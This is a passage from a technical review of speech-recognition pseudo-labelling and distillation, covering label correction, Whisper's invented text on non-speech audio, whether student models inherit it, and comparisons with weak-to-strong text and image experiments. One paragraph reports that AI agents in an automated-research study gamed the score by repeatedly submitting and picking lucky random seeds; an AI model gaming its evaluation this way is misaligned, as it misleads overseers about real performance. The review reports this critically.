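A language model can also rewrite the labels. *LESS* (Ding and Qian, 2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 180 hours of Mandarin with gold transcripts, then used it to label 1,590 hours of YouTube audio. Training on these labels lowered WER on meeting recordings from 17.7% to 15.9%. When a language model corrected every label first, WER was between 15.8% and 16.9%, depending on the model and the prompt, so correction improved WER by at most 0.1 percentage points and worsened it by as much as 1.0.

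WER fell to 15.0% only when Ding and Qian also dropped every label in which the language model had changed more than about a tenth of the text. The language model had barely changed the remaining labels, so most of the benefit may come from the selection. They didn't test the same selection with the original wording, which would have shown whether it does. On read speech like that in the gold transcripts, none of these changes made any real difference.

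### Subtracting a teacher's habits

A filter can't remove an error that runs through nearly all the labels for a given accent. Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, try to correct such errors in the student itself, with the help of gold transcripts from other accents. They fine-tune two copies of one model on the same recordings, one on gold transcripts and the other on pseudo-labels. Subtracting the parameters of the second copy from those of the first gives a correction,

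$$\tau = \theta_\text{gold} - \theta_\text{pseudo}$$

which should represent what the teacher's mistakes do to a student. They then train a third copy on pseudo-labels for the new accents and add $\lambda\tau$ to its parameters. They choose the strength $\lambda$ on the accents that have gold transcripts. In their tests the best values were around 0.2 to 0.3, and larger ones quickly made the model worse.

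The recordings are of English spoken in ten African accents. Five of the accents supply the correction for the other five, and vice versa. In one example, the teacher had written "as a vif" where the speaker said "has survived". The student trained on such labels transcribed "survives" in a new sentence as "is a vice", and the correction restored "survives".

| Average WER over ten accents | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
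|---|---|---|
| Before training | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Trained on gold transcripts of the other accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Trained on pseudo-labels | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Trained on pseudo-labels, then corrected | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Trained on gold transcripts of the same accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

For Tiny, the corrected student beats the one trained on gold transcripts of the right accents, but I doubt this means much. The gold-trained Tiny has a WER of 112.4% on Idoma-accented speech, which suggests that its decoder gets stuck repeating itself. On Twi-accented speech, which has only 58 test recordings, the gold-trained model inserts 670 words and the corrected student inserts 262, while their substitutions are about equal. Most of Tiny's improvement over plain pseudo-labels also comes from accents on which its WER was above 100%. The 2.2-point gain for Small is closer to what one could expect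 from a model that already works.

Lin and colleagues varied the teacher too, on five of the accents and with Tiny as the student.

| Teacher | Student trained on pseudo-labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Base | 74.36% | 58.04% |
| Whisper Small | 58.43% | 53.51% |
| Whisper Medium | 55.73% | 53.28% |
| Whisper Large-v2 | 65.22% | 48.48% |

Before correction, the largest teacher, Large-v2, doesn't produce the best student. Its student's WER of 103.39% on Hausa-accented speech accounts for much of the gap, but that student also does worse than Medium's on the other four accents. Lin and colleagues don't report the error rates of the teachers' labels, so Large-v2's transcripts may have been worse here, or they may have been harder for such a small student to learn from.

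They also computed separate corrections for groups of similar voices and averaged them. With Whisper Small as the student and Large-v2 as the teacher, this lowered the average from 45.36% to 41.92%. With Medium as the teacher, the grouped version scored 40.46%, but the benefit is unclear because the paper gives two averages for the single correction, 40.49% and 43.10%.

The approach assumes that the teacher makes the same kinds of mistakes on the accents with gold transcripts as on those without. When it doesn't, the correction can make transcription worse. When Small was trained on Large-v2's labels, the correction raised its WER on Hausa-accented speech from 55.02% to 65.33%.

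## Invented text and how it passes from teacher to student

Invented sentences are a teacher model's most misleading fault because they read like any others, so a reader without the recording can't tell that nobody said them. Misheard words are often easier to spot because they don't fit their sentences. A student model can have a lower error rate than its teacher and still invent sentences as its teacher does.

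### Telling invented text from other errors

*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) separates hallucinations from two other kinds of error. In a phonetic error, the output sounds like the speech, as when "millimeter" becomes "miller made her". In a loop, which the paper calls an oscillation, the output repeats itself, as when a dozen "ay"s appear around the word "indeed". A hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the speech in sound or meaning. For example, one of the paper's models turned a remark about a Captain Lake's appearance into a question about somebody called Annabel.

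Their automatic test counts an output as a hallucination if its WER is above 30%, its meaning is far from the reference (a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same and 0 unrelated), and a language model scores it as reasonably fluent. They chose the cut-offs based on how the errors in their own data were distributed.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) instead uses GPT-4o mini, a language model, to compare each output with its reference. The paper's hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of recordings whose output GPT-4o mini labels a hallucination. On a set of very inaccurate transcripts, two human reviewers gave the same label 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini's label matched a reviewer's 60% of the time. Its labels matched those from Frieske and Shi's cut-offs only 10% of the time, so hallucination rates from different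 studies are hard to compare. HER also counts outputs that seriously change the meaning, such as by naming the wrong medicine, and some of these may be ordinary mishearings.

Recordings without speech avoid most of this difficulty. Their correct transcript is empty, so any text is invented, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out. The measured rate of invented text still depends on whether punctuation counts. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips and some output, if only a full stop, for all of them.

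### Why word error rate hides it

WER is undefined for a recording in which nobody speaks, because the reference contains no words. Most test sets contain only segments trimmed to speech, so a model that transcribes music as sentences scores no worse on them.

Invented text in speech recordings raises the WER, but the effect is easy to miss in the average. Suppose the recordings in a test set average 15 words and a model adds an invented ten-word sentence to one in a hundred. The WER rises by 10/1,500, or about 0.7 percentage points. Changing the text normalizer can change the WER by at least as much.

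Two models with the same WER can therefore have very different HERs. On recordings of financial calls, Atwany and colleagues measured a WER of 4.6% for both the student of Whisper medium.en and Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. The HER was 0.6% for the student and 2.7% for Qwen2-Audio. A high WER can also be misleading. On simulated air traffic control, large-v3 had a WER of 65.3% but an HER of 17.6%, largely because it wrote flight numbers in digits where the reference spelled them out.

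Loops, by contrast, raise the average WER out of proportion to how often they occur. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Malay and measured a WER of 60.7% on Malaysian speech. Without the roughly 1% of recordings in which the model looped, the WER was 33.9%.

### How often Whisper invents text

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) audited Whisper on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some of the speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury, and the others are a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. They sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

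The researchers found the invented text by comparing the two runs. When a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about a mixing bowl in the April run and one about egg wash in the May run. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 312 transcripts, which came from 187 segments, or 1.4% of all segments.

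Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these 312 transcripts harmful. In 19% the invented text was violent, sexual or stereotyping, in 13% it made up names, relationships or illnesses, and in 8% it imitated an authority, for instance by thanking viewers or sending them to a website. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, Whisper added a blood-soaked stroller. Invented text was more common for speakers whose recordings had long pauses. Such pauses are typical of aphasia, so the fault affects people with aphasia more than others.

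The 1.4% figure is probably too low even for these interviews. If Whisper added "thank you for watching" in both runs, the two transcripts would match and the program would not select the segment. Cutting the interviews into sentences also removed much of the silence between them.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcription and tests it on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified. The model invented no harmful text but got stuck in loops on ten recordings, so its hallucination rate would be higher in a study that counts loops as hallucinations.

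In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper on audio without speech. They collected 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather and other sounds, plus artificial noise and silence. They removed anything labelled as containing a human voice, and all music, because the labels did not reliably show whether it included singing. Whisper large-v3 output letters or numbers for 40.3% of the recordings, and 9.1% of those outputs contained loops.

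"Thank you" and "thanks for watching" together make up 35% of the outputs, and the ten most common outputs make up half. Some outputs are credits for subtitle writers. The type of sound matters less than one might expect, with rates between 31% and 49% for the six main categories.

The length of the recording matters more. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of the recordings to set lengths, and Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. They also added non-speech sounds before or after 80 speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected loops or stock phrases in 0.3% of the outputs with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with thirty seconds. A recognizer can therefore do well on short, clean clips and fail when a long stretch of noise comes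 before or after the same speech.

Other studies report much higher rates for the same model. Zolkepli found words in 89.9% of large-v3's outputs on 1,168 non-speech clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% on its own non-speech test. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Barański and colleagues fixed the language as English and kept most of Whisper's default settings, which include checks for silence. Zolkepli did not fix the language and used plain decoding.

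Newer recognizers also invent text when the audio contains only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested several on noise-only files. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files. The paper's own model, trained to recognize when the signal is uncertain, did so for 4.5%.

### Where the invented text could come from

There are at least four possible sources, and researchers have tested them to different degrees.

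| Possible source | What has been tested |
|---|---|
| Captions over music or silence, such as thanks at the end of a video | Indirectly: the invented phrases resemble video captions, and a model copies wrong transcripts that recur |
| Segments paired with text from elsewhere in the recording | Directly, with mismatched transcripts added to audiobook training data |
| A decoder that continues fluently when the sound carries little information | Partly, by comparing designs and by altering a model's internal signals |
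| A teacher's pseudo-labels over non-speech | Zolkepli argues for a related route, through filtering, but does not measure it |

Frieske and Shi ran the most direct experiment. They trained the same encoder-decoder model on 360 hours of audiobooks, with or without 10,000 extra recordings (about 8% more data) that had the wrong transcripts. They varied whether the wrong transcripts and the recordings were repeated. The WER in the table is the average over four LibriSpeech sets.

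| Mismatched pairs added | WER | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong transcript | 13.9% | More invented text when noise precedes the speech |
| Repeated recordings, each time with a different wrong transcript | 12.2% | Little change |
| Different recordings with the same few wrong transcripts | 27.4% | The model writes out the repeated transcripts |
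| Ten wrong pairs, repeated many times | 15.4% | More loops |

Researchers tested how easily each model hallucinated by adding a second of loud noise to the start of recordings it transcribed well. The patterns became clear when they doubled the number of training recordings paired with wrong transcripts. The model trained on different wrong transcripts for different recordings then hallucinated more, and its hallucinations were mostly new sentences rather than copies of training text. Noise spread over the whole recording mainly caused ordinary mishearings.

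The first and third kinds of mismatch in the table fit the frequency argument fairly well. WER rises by only 2.5 points when the wrong transcripts all differ, but the model learns the few wrong transcripts that recur across thousands of recordings. The varied mismatches still do damage that WER on clean speech hardly shows. Like out-of-sync captions, they may train the decoder to rely more on the preceding words than on the audio, which would matter most when noise covers the start of a sentence.

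The repeated transcripts resemble captions over music, where thousands of videos end with the same thanks over different tunes. That would explain why the text Whisper most often invents comes from videos. However, all of Frieske and Shi's mismatched recordings contained speech, so a direct test would train one model with such captions over music and another without them, then compare the two on silence. Radford and colleagues kept some segments without speech so that Whisper could learn to mark them as silent, but this evidently did not stop it from inventing text.

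Evidence is mixed on whether the decoder causes invented text. If the text came only from a decoder that acts as a language model, CTC recognizers should be largely free of it. Atwany and colleagues tested HuBERT, a CTC model trained on LibriSpeech transcripts. On YouTube conversations, it had a higher WER than Whisper large-v3 (21.3% against 15.5%) but a lower HER (2.4% against 7.9%). On meetings, both its WER and its HER were higher than Whisper's, with an HER of 29.5% against 10.1%. Some of the HuBERT outputs counted as hallucinations may have been garbled words that GPT-4o mini misclassified as invented text.

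The encoder is involved too. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped one block of encoder layers at a time in a CTC recognizer and a transducer. Skipping a middle block made little difference, but skipping the last one changed the output on nearly every recording. In both models, the decoder becomes able to read text from the encoder's vectors at this last stage. Sayed and colleagues describe a failure there as a precondition for hallucination, but don't claim that it explains the invented sentences themselves.

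Aparin and colleagues found that the vectors in Whisper's encoder already differ between recordings that lead to invented text and those that don't. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. By adjusting some of these numbers, they reduced the share of non-speech recordings on which large-v3 hallucinated from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. So the decoder often writes text even though the encoder's output contains signs that it shouldn't.

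### Whether students inherit it

A teacher's invented text can reach a student most directly as a pseudo-label. If Whisper transcribes thousands of pieces of music as "thanks for watching" and nobody removes those labels, the student trains on repeated wrong transcripts like those in Frieske and Shi's experiment. Distil-Whisper removed labels that differed from the human transcripts, and Granary's filter looks for phrases that Whisper often invents.

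Zolkepli argues that this kind of filtering creates a problem of its own. Whisper mostly invents text on recordings without speech, so the filter mostly removes those recordings. The remaining data has almost no examples for which the correct output is an empty transcript, so the student doesn't learn to write nothing when a recording contains only music. On such audio, Zolkepli writes, it reverts to producing fluent text, as the teacher does.

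Cutting audio down to the parts with speech removes these examples before the filter runs. To measure this, Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for failures of large-v3. A clip counted as a failure if the output repeated a token at least six times in a row, or if it contained words when a separate detector had found no speech.

| Collection | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|
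| AudioSet (YouTube clips, not cut to speech) | 54.70% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphones) | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech) | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 (conference calls) | 0.39% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speech) | 0.05% |

AudioSet is a collection of sounds, and many of its clips contain no speech, so most of the gap between it and GigaSpeech presumably reflects how much non-speech each contains. That supports Zolkepli's claim that speech collections hide the problem. The figures don't show how a student trained on either collection would behave.

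Filtering can't be the whole explanation either. If the developers had kept the music paired with "thanks for watching", the student would have learned the mistake directly from it. Zolkepli's argument is really for keeping the recording and replacing its label with an empty transcript. Canary's developers did something similar with the non-speech audio they added, so the argument applies much less to Canary than to Distil-Whisper.

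It is also unclear why a student would reproduce the teacher's behaviour if its training data contained no examples of it. A model trained from scratch on filtered labels might output different text for music, or none. But Distil-Whisper starts with a copy of Whisper's encoder and two of its decoder layers, so it could inherit the behaviour through these parameters even if every pseudo-label were correct.

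Zolkepli does not measure whether Distil-Whisper or any similar student inherits invented text from its teacher. The main comparison covers five models: Whisper large-v2, large-v3 and large-v3-turbo, and two versions fine-tuned on Malay. The closest to a student is large-v3, which learned mostly from large-v2's transcripts. It writes words less often than large-v2 on all three kinds of non-speech. On silence, for example, the rates are 61.9% for large-v3 and 85.7% for large-v2. We can't tell from this comparison whether large-v3 picked up the fault from those transcripts, because OpenAI also changed the rest of the training data.

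Atwany and colleagues tested distilled students, but only on recordings with speech. The table compares the HER of Whisper large-v2 and its Distil-Whisper student on eight of their 13 test sets.

| Test recordings | Whisper large-v2 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| Conversations from YouTube | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Medical consultations (acted) | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Phone recordings made at home | 17.9% | 16.0% |
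| Supreme Court | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Financial calls | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Air traffic control (simulated) | 19.6% | 29.6% |
| Speech with noise designed to cause errors | 57.6% | 64.3% |

The student has a lower HER than its teacher on six of the 13 sets, a higher HER on six and the same HER on one. Several of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, which means little with at most 1,000 recordings per set. Where the differences are large, the student does better on meetings, which were part of its training audio, and worse on air traffic control and deliberately damaged speech, which are unlike anything it trained on. The students of two smaller Whisper models also have lower HERs than their teachers on meetings, and HERs 11 to 12 points higher on air traffic control.

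Some of these results depend on the instructions given to GPT-4o mini. Atwany and colleagues also had it sort errors into five categories instead of three. With five categories, the student's lead on meetings shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.8, while its deficit on air traffic control shrinks only from 10.0 to 7.3. The newer student of large-v3 is also worse than its teacher on air traffic control under this sorting, at 18.0% compared with 13.1%.

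These results make it unlikely that distillation simply copies the teacher's rate of invented text or reliably lowers it. Distil-Whisper's lower insertion rate on long recordings is compatible with this, since insertions only roughly measure invented text. Kumar and colleagues' GRPO student also inserts fewer words, but again the tests contain speech.

A direct test would be to train the same student design on three versions of the same Whisper-labelled audio. The first would keep the text Whisper invented for non-speech recordings, the second would drop those recordings, and the third would keep the recordings but give them empty transcripts. If Zolkepli is right, the second student should produce nearly as much text on silence as the first, and the third much less. Comparing a student trained from scratch with one that starts with Whisper's layers would show how much of the invented text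 comes from the copied parameters.

### Training a model to write nothing

Users can block much of the invented text without retraining the model. Barański and colleagues tested several remedies on speech combined with new background sounds. When the sounds came before or after the speech, Whisper's WER was 104.8%, mostly because of loops and other invented text. A good speech detector that passed only the speech to Whisper lowered it to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the output instead lowered it to 17.1%, and using both methods lowered it to 6.5%.

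Filtering out a list of phrases can delete real speech, because people do say things like "thank you". Barański and colleagues left such common expressions off the list, even though "thank you" makes up a quarter of what Whisper writes over non-speech. Zolkepli also notes that these remedies leave the model unchanged, and that some popular software for running models lacks Whisper's own checks.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusts particular attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a sequence the model draws on. It reports over 80% less invented text on non-speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. A more common approach is to train on non-speech audio with empty transcripts, as was done for both Malay models in Zolkepli's comparison. To check whether these models could still transcribe speech, Zolkepli used text-to-speech programs to generate audio of the phrases that Whisper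 tends to invent, in 83 languages, and counted how many each model recovered.

| | Large-v3 | Malay large-v2 | Malay turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written on silence (42 clips) | 61.9% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Words written on music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 69.7% | 31.0% |
| Words written on other non-speech (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 76.0% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

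The Malay turbo model writes by far the least text, but it recovers only 41.1% of the spoken phrases and writes nothing on 58.0% of the clips in which someone repeats a word or phrase. Zolkepli concludes that the model has learned to write less in general, not to detect speech.

The comparison can't separate that reluctance from the effects of specializing in Malay, because the test phrases come from 83 languages and both Malay models have become almost useless in most of the others. The Malay large-v2 model invents far more text than the turbo model but recovers even fewer phrases, so the loss of phrases doesn't simply grow with how much a model has learned to stay silent.

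Zolkepli's own training runs are a better test. All of them start from large-v3 and train on non-speech with empty transcripts, plus some Malay speech and clips of repeated words. The runs form 33 pairs, and training settings vary between pairs. The two runs in each pair differ only in that one also trains on 22,845 synthetic clips in which a voice actually speaks a phrase from the list. The model trained on those clips has to use the sound to decide whether "thanks for watching" is the right output.

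Without the spoken phrases, no run recovered more than 60.2% of the test phrases, compared with 69.8% before training. Adding them raised recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. It also reduced invented text on 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector had found no speech. This happened in 31 pairs, by a median of 11.8 points. In the other two pairs, the run without spoken phrases had come to write very little text. One of those runs wrote words on only 7.1% of the recordings, but it recovered only 29.2% of the phrases and its LibriSpeech WER had tripled to 11.3%.

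Adding spoken phrases to the training data made the models invent less text, even though the share of empty transcripts fell from 77% to 47%. Every run processed the same number of clips, so the models trained with speech saw fewer examples of silence. This is good evidence that a model needs examples of both speech and silence.

With the spoken phrases included, the median run still wrote words on about 80% of the 4,421 recordings. Large-v3 wrote words on 99.9% of them, because Zolkepli chose the recordings by searching for large-v3's failures. The run that Zolkepli considers best wrote words on 47.8% of the recordings and on only one of the 42 silent clips, and it recovered 82.7% of the phrases. But its WER on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. All 66 runs did worse than large-v3 on that multilingual test.

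Familiarity may also explain part of the higher recovery, because the training and test phrases come from the same list and the same speech synthesizers. These particular phrases may not matter, since the clips containing them also added speech from dozens of languages, while most of the other speech in the training data was Malay. A third set of runs, with the same amount of ordinary speech in the same languages, would show whether the model needs training on the phrases it tends to invent or just on more varied speech.

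## Speech compared with text and image experiments

Researchers also ask whether text models can exceed the labels they were trained on, and most of them start from the OpenAI study that gave PGR its name. Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people have to train models more capable than themselves, so they used a small language model in place of the people. They fine-tuned it on half of a dataset with gold labels, used it to label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. To measure the ceiling, they trained the same large model on gold labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pre-training as the smallest.

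| Task | What a label is | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

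The students outperformed their teachers in nearly every pairing. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language datasets, but less of it in chess with the teacher held fixed.

The image experiment is smaller. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 photographs. The students were two DINO networks, which had learned from images without labels, and training added only one new layer on top of each. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The larger student's PGR was lower despite its higher accuracy because the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its ceiling was wider.

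Burns and colleagues improved on ordinary fine-tuning in the language tasks by letting the student partly trust itself:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_\text{teacher}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's prediction and $\hat f$ is the same prediction rounded to a definite answer. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75. At that value, if the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the student leans towards "false", the target for "true" is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23, so training pushes the student further towards its own answer. This loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

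A speech model that trains on its own output can start producing empty transcripts, as happened in the self-training experiments. Burns and colleagues avoided the equivalent failure by setting the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "true". This works for tasks with two equally common answers, but it has no obvious counterpart for transcripts.

### What the text students copied

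Large students began to learn their teacher's mistakes before finishing one pass through the data. When Burns and colleagues used gold labels to choose the best point to stop training, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 in reward modelling. They call this cheating because the method was meant to work without gold labels. More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

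They then built sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. When the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its labels exactly, the student barely improved on them. When a program flipped labels at random, the student was much more accurate than the labels. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to each question as a hint, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

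Two techniques that help speech students did little in Burns and colleagues' experiments. They tried to make students give the same answer to reworded questions, which is roughly what masking does for sound, and saw no improvement. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%. These were preliminary trials without careful tuning. Bad labels are easier to filter out in speech, where the worst ones are repeated phrases or text from another part of the recording, than in a two-answer task, where wrong labels look the same as right ones.

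### Later work on text and images

The gap to the ceiling has been hard to close. *Vision Superalignment* extended the approach to newer image models in 2024. The studies of corrupted photographs and misleading backgrounds described earlier found conditions in which image students lose their advantage. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in the early text studies remained behind gold-trained models, and treats the problem as one of choosing which weak labels to believe, which speech researchers would call filtering.

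The largest reported gain is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion.

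That 0.97 should be treated with some caution, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues report that some agents exploited this by picking lucky random seeds. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's own untrained guesses were much poorer. This resembles the bank-call student's failure in Hindi, where none of its attempts contained the right words, so grading could not select a good one. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

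### Where speech differs

In speech distillation, the student is usually weaker than the teacher because the aim is speed. *StreamHear* (2026), for example, uses a teacher that hears the whole recording to train a student that has to transcribe as the sound arrives. In self-training, the two are often the same network. The theory does not strictly require a stronger student, since Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that a student can improve on an equally strong teacher when the number of pseudo-labels is right. But when a speech student does so, the reason is usually more audio, masking or a language model, none of which plays a part in the text experiments.

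The GPT-4 models were already trained on a great deal of human text, so they needed the labels mainly to learn which question to answer. Whisper had no such pre-training. It learned to transcribe from the captions themselves, so if it exceeds them, the reason cannot be that the captions drew out an ability it already had. Whisper is the more striking case in this respect, though the two cases differ. Recognizers pre-trained on unlabelled audio are closer to the DINO students, which had already learned visual features from images without labels.

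Burns and colleagues used gold labels only to train the teacher and to measure the results. Speech studies often mix gold transcripts into the student's training data, use them to filter the teacher's labels, or add a language model. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) combines the output of several recognizers and corrects it with a language model before training the student. A student trained this way may outperform each recognizer without correcting any of their errors itself.

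Both speech recognizers and small text models make errors that are systematic, rather than random, to a student model that can detect their causes. But speech has an advantage that has little to do with the teacher, which is that wrong labels can be spread across many different words. The right word can therefore be the most common label even if it makes up far less than half of them. When there are only two possible answers, all the wrong labels agree, so the right answer needs more than half.

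A person who knows the language can usually settle what was said by listening again. Attia and colleagues put the price of high-quality transcripts at $150 or more per hour of speech, so ten hours might cost a developer $1,500. That is enough to choose when to stop training, or to find out whether a teacher's labels help at all. Using correct labels for these purposes counts as cheating in the text experiments, but in speech it is an ordinary expense.

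### Which speech studies count

Weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense requires a student that would beat its teacher if trained on gold labels, has the relevant skill from pre-training, and learns the task only from the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues use much the same criteria to distinguish their work from the image version of noisy student training, whose students start from random parameters and see gold labels. The table leaves out the fifth point because a person can determine the truth in every row by listening.

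| Study | Student compared with teacher | Skill before the labels | Gold transcripts or outside models | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, web captions | Teachers are people | None | Language detectors in the filters | Mixed |
| Noisy student training (Park and colleagues) | Similar or larger | None | Gold transcripts and a language model | Systematic |
| Noisy student training with pre-training (Zhang and colleagues) | Same size, later larger | Pre-trained on audio | Gold transcripts and a language model | Systematic |
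| SlimIPL | Same network | First phase on gold transcripts | Gold transcripts | Systematic |
| Distil-Whisper | Smaller | Layers copied from the teacher | Gold transcripts in the filter | Systematic |
| Whisper large-v3 | Same size | None reported | A million hours of weak transcripts | Mixed |
| Corrupted TED talks (Attia and colleagues) | Teacher is a program | Pre-trained on audio | None without the language model | Random |
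| African accents (Lin and colleagues) | Smaller | Already a recognizer | Gold transcripts of other accents | Systematic |
| Police radio, Qwen3 taught by Whisper | More accurate in Chicago | Already a recognizer | Llama in the filter | Systematic |
| Bank calls, labels from Whisper Tiny (Kumar and colleagues) | Larger | Pre-trained on audio and text, then audiobooks | None for the calls | Systematic |

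Only the bank calls meet all three conditions. The student combines WavLM-Large, an encoder pre-trained on audio, with a billion-parameter language model, while Whisper Tiny has 39 million parameters. When trained on gold transcripts, the student is far more accurate than Tiny's labels. Its gold-transcribed audiobooks count as prior skill here, much as human text does for GPT-4.

The student beat Tiny's labels when it used them to grade its own attempts, but not with ordinary fine-tuning. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning nearly always produced a student that beat its labels.

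The difference may come from how strongly each study's training encouraged the student to copy its teacher. The language students trained on the teacher's probabilities for at most two passes and stopped early, while the bank-call student trained on finished transcripts for five passes. But the chess students also made five passes over definite answers, without early stopping, and they rarely fell below their teachers. Chess may differ because each answer is a single move, while a transcript is a long string in which each wrong word becomes context for the next. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

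The TED talk experiment with corrupted transcripts is the speech counterpart of the experiments with randomly flipped labels, and both show the same large gain. In the experiment on Chicago police recordings, a better model learned from a worse one, but it was already better before that training began. Most of the other studies are more accurately described as "self-training" or "distillation".

### Lip-reading from labels made by ear

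In lip-reading, the teacher model's input carries more information about the words than the student's. Afouras, Chung and Zisserman (2019), in *ASR is all you need*, ran an audio recognizer (the teacher) on the soundtrack of unlabelled videos and trained a second model (the student) to produce the same text from the silent picture. They showed that lip-reading models can be trained without human transcripts. The student's task is much harder than the teacher's, since "pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost the same on the lips.

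*Advances and Challenges in Deep Lip Reading* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a lip-reading student model learned better from a teacher model trained on video than from one trained on audio, apparently because the student could learn from the video teacher more easily. In response, the researchers built a teacher that used both audio and video.

*Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) describes USR 2.0, a single network that recognises speech from sound, lip movements or both. Its teacher is a running average of the student's weights, as in momentum pseudo-labelling. The teacher receives the intact sound and video. The student receives versions with stretches blanked out, as sound alone, video alone or both together, and is trained to match the teacher's labels in each case.

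The network has two outputs, so there are two kinds of pseudo-label. A CTC layer produces the whole transcript at once. A decoder writes one token at a time, which is slow but more accurate on familiar speech. On long or unfamiliar recordings, the decoder skips passages or gets stuck repeating itself. In the original USR, each output learned only from its own kind of label, so a bad decoder label damaged the student's decoder and, through the running average, the teacher's too.

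USR 2.0 feeds the finished CTC transcript into the teacher's decoder, which predicts the next token at every position in a single step. Together, these predictions may not form a sensible sentence. In one example, the CTC transcript contained "everyone's". The decoder predicted "is" after "everyone" and "s" after the apostrophe, which together make "iss". This does no harm in training, because the student's decoder receives the same CTC text and only has to learn the best next token at each position. It also learns to predict the CTC transcript. On a random half of the training steps, the teacher's decoder writes token by token as before, so that the student learns to continue text that a decoder wrote.

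Haliassos and colleagues tested small versions of both models on recordings from other sources. The models had been trained on TED talks, only 30 hours of which had gold transcripts. Both picked the most likely token at each step.

| Test | USR | USR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, sound only | 25.3% | 15.4% |
| WildVSR, lips only | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| AVSpeech (YouTube), sound and lips | 34.7% | 25.0% |

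The AVSpeech reference transcripts came from Whisper, so they contain its errors. On long recordings, decoding with a wide search through candidate transcripts narrows the gap between the two models, but it takes a lot of time and memory.

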